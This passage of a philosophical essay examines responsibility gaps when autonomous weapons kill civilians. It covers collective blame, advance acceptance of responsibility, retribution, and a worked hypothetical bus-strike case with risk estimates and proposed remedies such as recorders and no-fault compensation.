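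Robillard worries that believing in a responsibility gap is itself harmful, because designers and officers who see the weapon's choices as separate from their own have less reason to examine what they did. The history of military inquiries supports him. Investigators found many human errors behind the Kunduz hospital attack, and they would find many in most failures involving software.

### Blaming the army or the company

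Another reply is that an organisation can be to blame when none of its members is. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013) that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility, so autonomous weapons fit into a familiar system.

Responsibility can disappear within a group, such as a committee. Suppose three officers may approve a launch only if a majority agrees that the software is reliable and a majority agrees that the road is empty. In fact, the software is unreliable and the road is not empty.

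| Officer | Is the software reliable? | Is the road empty? | Would this officer launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | The rule requires approval |

Two of the three officers would have refused. Officer B was right about the road, and officer C was right about the software. Officer A was wrong about both but could not have decided either vote alone. Each officer has a partial excuse, though the group plainly made a bad decision.

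*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that if a procedure for such decisions never leaves a responsibility gap and never splits responsibility for different parts of the decision among different people, then one person must be deciding alone. Armies come close to this when they give one commander the final say over a launch. They cannot do the same for the weapon's whole life, because no single person could write the software, test it, approve it and watch the road. That work needs different experts, so some responsibility has to be split among them.

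Blaming the organisation is therefore often accurate, and it supports a state apology, compensation and new procedures. But an army cannot feel guilt or go to prison, and the officers who made the choices may have moved on by the time anyone reaches a finding. Group blame deters people only if it affects somebody's budget, promotion or job. If a ministry accepts collective responsibility for the bus strike but changes nothing for anyone inside it, the families have received little more than a public statement.

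### Accepting responsibility in advance

If no individual is to blame, perhaps somebody could agree beforehand to take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility. A person of high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the weapon does, even without any other causal link to its actions, and in return enjoys the prestige of the office.

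Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed something similar in 2022, called a "moral gambit". Designers, developers and users would accept responsibility for a weapon's unpredictable effects as well as the intended ones, knowing that they may be unlucky. Institutions would make the gamble fairer by requiring interpretable systems, ethics audits and a process for correcting mistakes. Taddeo and Blanchard limit the proposal to non-lethal weapons, so it would not cover the munition in the bus case.

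Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that armies would honour such promises. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake. An inquiry found no violation of the law, two senior generals recommended punishing nobody, and the defence secretary agreed. Chomanski sees little reason to expect an army to punish an official who accepted responsibility for a machine's actions if it punishes nobody for a strike that people planned and carried out themselves.

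The opposite danger is that the army punishes the official as a scapegoat. If a general accepts responsibility for a munition and takes every precaution, but it still hits a bus, having signed a form doesn't mean the general did anything wrong. Sparrow's complaint about unfairness to the officer still applies. Consent from lower ranks also means less, because refusing to sign could end a career.

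People can take on duties by agreement, though not guilt. An army could require a named general to explain any wrongful strike in public, meet the families, make sure they are compensated and resign if wrongful strikes continue. Those are fair conditions for a powerful job, but prison would be fair only if the general had done something to deserve it.

### Wanting someone to suffer

Victims' families may want somebody punished even when nobody deserves it. Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016, and worried that the wish to punish would persist and could lead to scapegoating or a loss of trust in the law.

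The wish to blame someone is understandable, and a government that ignores it risks trouble, but blaming the wrong person adds an injustice. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) counts it as a gap when the law makes the wrong party liable, as well as when it makes nobody liable. By that standard, convicting the operator of the bus munition would not close the gap.

Danaher has since argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices in which every option wrongs somebody, and handing the choice to a machine can spare them the guilt. The idea has some appeal for a hospital short of ventilators, but much less in war, where guilt is one of the few things that make killing harder. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, wants the burden to stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. Filler adds that a commander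 who refuses to use AI can also have dirty hands if a well-constrained system would have harmed fewer civilians.

### Four gaps and what would fill them

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci showed in 2021 that writers had been using the term "responsibility gap" for several different problems. They distinguished gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and people's willingness to take up their duties beforehand. For a family that has lost someone to a military system, the practical distinction is between blame, criminal guilt, explanation and compensation.

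| What may be missing | When it is a real failure | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Somebody took an unjustified risk and nobody says so | An inquiry that covers the makers and approvers as well as the crew |
| Criminal guilt | Somebody deserves punishment but no offence fits | An offence of launching without the required checks |
| Explanation | Nobody can or will say why the person died | Recorders, saved software and a named official who must answer |
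| Compensation | Civilians bear the cost of a risk that others chose | Payment without proof of fault |

Unlike explanation and payment, blame and guilt can be absent without anything having gone wrong. If everybody acted well, nobody is to blame, and a court is right to acquit them. But a missing explanation or payment is always a loss to the family, however careful the army was. Simpson and Müller illustrate the point about payment with a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. Its maker may be right to sell it and still owe those patients compensation.

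Explanation gets the least attention of the four, though it may be what relatives ask for first. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), by Tigard, treats demanding reasons from people as an important way of holding them responsible. Those people can include the official who accepted the error rate, as well as the commander. The demand fails if they can only truthfully answer that nobody saved the image that triggered the attack.

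### The bus case when everyone takes care

Suppose everyone in the bus case had done better. The developer tests the software 3,000 times, with many kinds of bus, and finds no errors. The supplier's manual leaves nothing out, and the approving official reads the full report. The commander sends the reconnaissance drone, which finds the road closed and empty, and launches 20 minutes later. Then the local authorities unexpectedly open the road to move patients out of a hospital. Jamming cuts the link as before. Low sun and dust on the lens make the air-conditioning units look like an antenna, in a combination no tester had tried, and the munition kills the same 11 people.

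The risk was small when the commander took it. The tests could not rule out an error rate as high as 0.1 per cent per vehicle, so the chance of a false match among 40 vehicles was at most about 4 per cent. If she estimated a one in 20 chance that the road would reopen, the risk of hitting a civilian vehicle was at most about one in 500. Suppose also that shelling the radars would have put civilians at greater risk, and that several pilots would probably have died if the radars had been left alone.

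Nobody is to blame for these deaths. Robillard would call them a genuine accident, and Simpson and Müller would accept the launch if the risk was as low as the technology allowed. Even Sparrow's argument allows for such a case, because accidents like this are not typical of the weapon. A prosecutor would have no one to charge, and a court should refuse to imprison the operator even if a passenger's brother wants it.

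Even if nobody is to blame, the army still owes the victim a good deal. If the munition carried a recorder that survived the blast, and both governments let neutral experts examine it, the commander can tell his family what she knew, why she launched and what the camera recorded. The state can apologise and pay compensation without claiming that somebody was careless. If a general accepted responsibility for the weapon in advance, that general must now come forward.

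The ministry has more to explain than the commander, because it should expect up to about one such strike in 500 launches like this one. It may be able to defend that rate by comparing it with what artillery would have done, but it has to make the comparison and publish it. If it never made the comparison, somebody in the ministry was careless after all.
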